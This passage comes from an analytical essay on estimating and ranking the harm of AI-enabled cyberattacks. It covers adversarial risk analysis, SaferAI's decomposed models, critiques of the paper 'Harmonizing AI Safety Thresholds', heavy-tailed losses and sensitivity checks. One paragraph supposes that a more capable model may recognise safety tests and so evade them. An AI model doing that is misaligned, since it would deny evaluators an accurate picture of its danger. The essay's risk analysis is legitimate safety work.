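- A game with random outcomes draws the damage from each attack many times and works out the best moves for both sides each time.

The three-stage model solves

$$\min_{x} \, \max_{y} \, \min_{z} \, L(x, y, z)$$

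where *x* is the investment, *y* the attack, *z* the response and *L* the defender's loss. In this form, the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. Some terrorists may want that, but ransomware gangs want money.

Adversarial risk analysis allows for doubt about what the attacker wants. The analyst takes one side's point of view, usually the defender's, and assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims and beliefs. For each combination, the analyst calculates the attacker's best choice. The probability of an attack is the share of combinations in which the attacker would choose it.

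Suppose a group can attack a bank or a hospital. The defender thinks there is an 80 per cent chance the group wants money and a 20 per cent chance it wants to cause damage. These figures are invented.

| Target | Chance of success | Attackers' gain if they succeed | Damage if they succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10% | $10 million | $12 million |
| Hospital | 30% | $2 million | $40 million |

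A group that wants money expects $1 million from the bank and $0.6 million from the hospital, so it attacks the bank. A group that wants to cause damage attacks the hospital. Expected damage is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 12 = $3.36 million. The defender can halve the chance of success at only one target.

| Model of the attacker | Damage averted by protecting the bank | Damage averted by protecting the hospital |
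|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (80% bank, 20% hospital) | $0.48 million | $1.2 million |
| Always does the most damage | 0 | $6 million |
| Adversarial risk analysis | −$8.64 million | $1.2 million |

Protecting the bank cuts the average gain from attacking it to $0.5 million, so the group that wants money also turns to the hospital. The protection therefore makes things much worse, although the model with fixed probabilities predicts a small benefit. In all three models, the defender should protect the hospital first.

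The result depends on the attackers noticing the bank's new defences and comparing the two targets accurately, and on what the defender believes the attackers want. For cybercrime, ransom payments and stolen sums provide some evidence of what attackers gain. There is much less evidence on what someone planning an epidemic would want, so modelling bioterrorism with game theory means guessing attackers' motives instead of their actions.

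The same approach can predict displacement. Suppose attackers earn $60,000 a year each with a restricted model and would earn $42,000 with a substitute that is 70 per cent as good. If their switching costs are spread evenly between zero and $70,000, the 60 per cent whose costs are below $42,000 switch, as in the first example. If the substitute improves to 90 per cent as good, 77 per cent switch, and the restriction averts 27.5 units of harm. An analyst who kept the share at 60 per cent would estimate 41.4 units. As open models catch up, the harm a restriction averts falls faster than it would if the share of attackers who switch stayed fixed.

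### One total or many small estimates

SaferAI's cyber risk models calculate total damage from many narrow estimates. When SaferAI invited criticism of its work in 2026, one critic argued that it would be more accurate to show cybersecurity experts the AI model, tell them what it can do and ask how much damage it would cause in a year.

The critic mainly objected that multiplying narrow estimates leaves out factors that could each change the total enormously. Profitable attacks attract more attackers. Defenders respond to losses and may use the same model to find flaws in their own software. Attackers have already hit the easiest targets, and governments might intervene if the damage became severe. An expert who estimates the total directly can at least consider these factors.

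The critic also argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the modeller combines the answers, and that the method hides this. This doesn't quite follow, because small differences can compound when the factors are multiplied. Two experts whose answers differ by 20 per cent on each of ten factors would appear to agree, but if the same expert is always higher, their totals differ by a factor of about six.

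SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about. Experts asked for a total might each imagine a different scenario, and nobody could then tell a real disagreement from a misunderstanding. Splitting up the risk also shows where it comes from. In the team's model of ransomware against small firms, attackers without AI are more likely to fail at gaining administrator rights than at spreading to other machines, and the reverse is true for attackers using the best AI of late 2025. The estimated damage was also much more sensitive to BountyBench scores than to Cybench scores, so a developer that can run only one of them should probably choose BountyBench.

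The team conceded that fixed behaviour is probably the biggest weakness of its models. It also wasn't sure whether asking narrower questions still helps once the answers are combined. The studies it cited in favour of narrow questions date from 1988 to 1996, and it hadn't compared the two methods itself. It hopes to do so, and to use experts' direct estimates to find unrealistic parts of the detailed models.

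Someone comparing safety measures can also ask experts to estimate the total risk with and without each measure, as the survey on epidemic risk did for AI controls and DNA screening together. This lets experts allow for attackers' responses. But because measures interact, asking about every combination of ten would take 1,024 questions, so some decomposition is unavoidable when there are many measures. With only two or three, it makes sense to use both methods and investigate any large difference between their results.

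SaferAI compares its models to the first large probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, published in 1975. The US nuclear regulator partly rejected that study's findings in 1979, but the Three Mile Island accident that year developed from seemingly minor faults, which the study had identified as a major source of risk. The precedent is encouraging for models of accidents. It is less relevant to misuse, because people who misuse AI can change their methods in response to a safety study.

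### Faults in the published numbers

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives two very different estimates of how often AI-enabled attacks on large firms succeed. The harm calculation uses Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones, 0.60, while multiplying the steps of the paper's attack chain gives

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.65 \times 0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.084$$

The paper calls the sevenfold gap an open question. Part of it probably comes from two steps that the cyber range leaves out, getting into the network (0.6) and profiting from the attack (0.8). Without those two steps, the chain gives 0.17. The lack of active defenders on the range could account for much of the remaining gap. The chain's probabilities also come from SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against small firms, where the difficult steps may differ from those on the range.

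Using 0.084 in the harm calculation reduces the estimate for a public API by 23 per cent, from $67.9 billion to $52.4 billion a year. The estimate for trusted access falls by 44 per cent, from $316 million to $177 million. It falls by a larger percentage because attacks on large firms make up about half the harm that remains under trusted access.

Both this paper and SaferAI's models also treat most of their inputs as independent. Suppose there will be either 50 or 150 attacks next year, and the average damage per attack will be either $1 million or $3 million, with each value equally likely. If the number of attacks and the damage per attack are independent, expected damage is 100 × $2 million = $200 million. But attackers may make more attempts when attacks pay well. If the high values always occur together, expected damage is $250 million, and the chance of the worst outcome, $450 million,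 doubles from 25 to 50 per cent.

SaferAI's simulation doesn't represent this link between profit and attempts. SaferAI could add it with a copula, a function that links probability distributions, but hasn't because experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

Different kinds of attack also depend on one another. Criminals use stolen passwords to plant ransomware, for example, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds up password theft and ransomware as if they were independent. If 30 per cent of ransomware attacks begin with a stolen password, halving password theft could also prevent up to 15 per cent of ransomware harm, which the paper's totals would leave out.

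The paper assumes that AI gives defenders no help. The authors acknowledge that this is least plausible for phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. But they point out that even if defensive AI cancelled all the harm from the two lowest attacker tiers, a public release would still cause about $18 billion in harm a year.

### Rare and extreme losses

An average is a poor summary when most of the expected harm comes from very rare events. Suppose cyberattacks cost a country $10 million in an ordinary year, and each year there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack costing $100 billion. The true average is $110 million a year. A 20-year record has a 98 per cent chance of containing no such attack, in which case its average is one-eleventh of the true figure. If the record contains one, its average is about 46 times the true figure.

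The problem can be worse when losses have no typical maximum size. Analysts often describe such losses with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *x₀* is the smallest loss and a lower *α* makes extreme losses more common. The mean is *αx₀*/(*α* − 1) if *α* is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With a smallest loss of $1 million:

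| *α* | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million |
| 1.2 | $1.8 million | $6 million |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million |
| 1.05 | $1.9 million | $21 million |
| 1 | $2 million | Infinite |

It is hard to distinguish an *α* of 1.1 from one of 1.05 using data on ordinary losses, but the mean is nearly twice as high at 1.05. When *α* is 1.1, half of the mean comes from losses above $1 billion, which are only one in 2,000 losses. A simulation of 1,000 losses has a 61 per cent chance of including none of these, so two analysts who run the same model could get very different averages by chance.

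Real losses are finite, so an analyst can cap them, but the choice of cap affects the estimated mean. Counting every loss above $1 billion as exactly $1 billion reduces the mean for an *α* of 1.1 from $11 million to $6 million. It is safer to estimate ordinary and catastrophic losses separately, and to report the chance of exceeding a few fixed amounts alongside the average. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does neither for its cyber totals, which it calculates by multiplying single values instead of ranges.

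### Checking a comparison

The simplest check is to change one input at a time until the best option changes. In the worked example comparing testing with restriction, the best option was a triggered restriction, where the developer tests the model and restricts it only if the test flags it. The table shows when another option becomes best.

| Input | Value used | Best option changes, cheap case | Best option changes, costly case |
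|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 20% | Below 1.5% or above 21% | Below 4% or above 53% |
| Harm if it is dangerous and public | 1,000 | Below 128 or above 1,070 | Below 349 or above 3,870 |
| Sensitivity of the test | 80% | Below 79% | Below 14% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | Above 15% | Above 72% |
| Cost of the test | 5 | Above 7.6 | Above 104 |
| Share of harm left under restriction | 5% | Above 88% | Above 67% |

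In the costly case, the developer would still choose correctly if any one of these values were wrong by half. In the cheap case, an error of two percentage points in the chance of danger or the sensitivity could change the answer, but such a small error wouldn't matter much because triggered and standing restrictions have nearly the same expected loss. The developer should therefore treat them as roughly tied.

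Inputs can also be wrong together. A more capable model may be both more likely to be dangerous and better at recognising tests, which would lower the test's sensitivity. In the costly case, raising the chance of danger to 40 per cent or lowering the sensitivity to 50 per cent doesn't change the best option on its own. With both changes, a triggered restriction loses 267 and a standing one loses 220, so the developer should restrict the model whatever the test finds.

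*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that a public release of a model like Mythos Preview would cause more than $1 billion of harm a year, whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. The conclusion also holds if the success rate against large firms is 0.084, if defensive AI cancels all harm from the two lowest tiers, or if any two of these three unfavourable assumptions are combined. But if cybercrime costs $100 billion and both of the other assumptions apply, the harm is only about $0.55 billion. That combination is unlikely, but changing one input at a time would not reveal it.

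Analysts should also compare their models with incident data, which SaferAI hasn't yet done. Total losses are too uncertain to be much help, so they should check narrower predictions. The paper's figures imply that, without AI, about 25,000 ransomware attacks on large firms succeed each year. A freely available model like Mythos Preview would add 3,000 (12 per cent) if the success rate for the extra attempts is 0.60, but only 420 (1.7 per cent) if it is 0.084. An insurer that normally handles 2,500 such claims a year could probably tell which rate is closer, because it would see about 300 extra claims at the higher rate and about 40 at the lower. One that handles 400 a year probably couldn't, because its claims vary from year to year by about as much as the two predictions differ.

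Analysts should write down their predictions before they see the results, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. Zhang argues that evaluators should also specify the attacker in advance, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. The proposed description covers the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without it, a developer whose test shows that a model helps graduates but not schoolchildren could decide afterwards that it had been worried only about schoolchildren.

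A developer can then update its estimates as it learns from deployment. Suppose it thinks the share of impostors among users in its trusted-access programme is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100. It investigates 200 randomly chosen users. If it finds no impostors, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 14 per cent. If it finds one, the probability rises to 62 per cent. These figures assume that the investigation never misses an impostor. If it misses half of them, finding none reduces the probability only to 29 per cent, so a developer that ignores how much its monitoring misses will become confident too quickly.

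Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose automating this kind of update. Their system predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the real behaviour differs, and estimates whether the data, the hardware or the model is the likely cause. It then revises its estimates and can change how the AI system uses those components. This could help detect accidents, because a rising failure rate should show up in the AI system's behaviour. It would help little with displacement, because the first company's data doesn't show attackers switching to another company's model.

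### When the ranking is more reliable than the total

An analyst may be able to rank measures even when their totals are very uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates annual AI-enabled harm for three estimates of the total cost of cybercrime.

| Cost of cybercrime | Public API | API with safety filters | Trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $7.9 billion | $0.06 billion |
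| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $0.32 billion |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | $78.7 billion | $0.63 billion |

The totals vary tenfold, but the order stays the same because the baseline multiplies every figure in a row equally. The order would also stay the same if the harm were divided differently between attacker tiers, because in every tier the paper's exposure factor is lower for trusted access than for a filtered API, and lower for a filtered API than for an unfiltered one.

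The exposure factors are still guesses, and varying the baseline doesn't test them. The order could change if a trusted-access programme gave impostors a much better hacking tool than the public has, or if wide access helped defenders more than attackers.

A reliable ranking by harm doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking by marginal value. If safety filters are already in place, moving to trusted access averts $7.8 billion a year if cybercrime costs $100 billion, $39.0 billion if it costs $500 billion, and $78.1 billion if it costs $1 trillion. If the move cost legitimate users $20 billion a year, it would be worthwhile in the second and third cases but not in the first.
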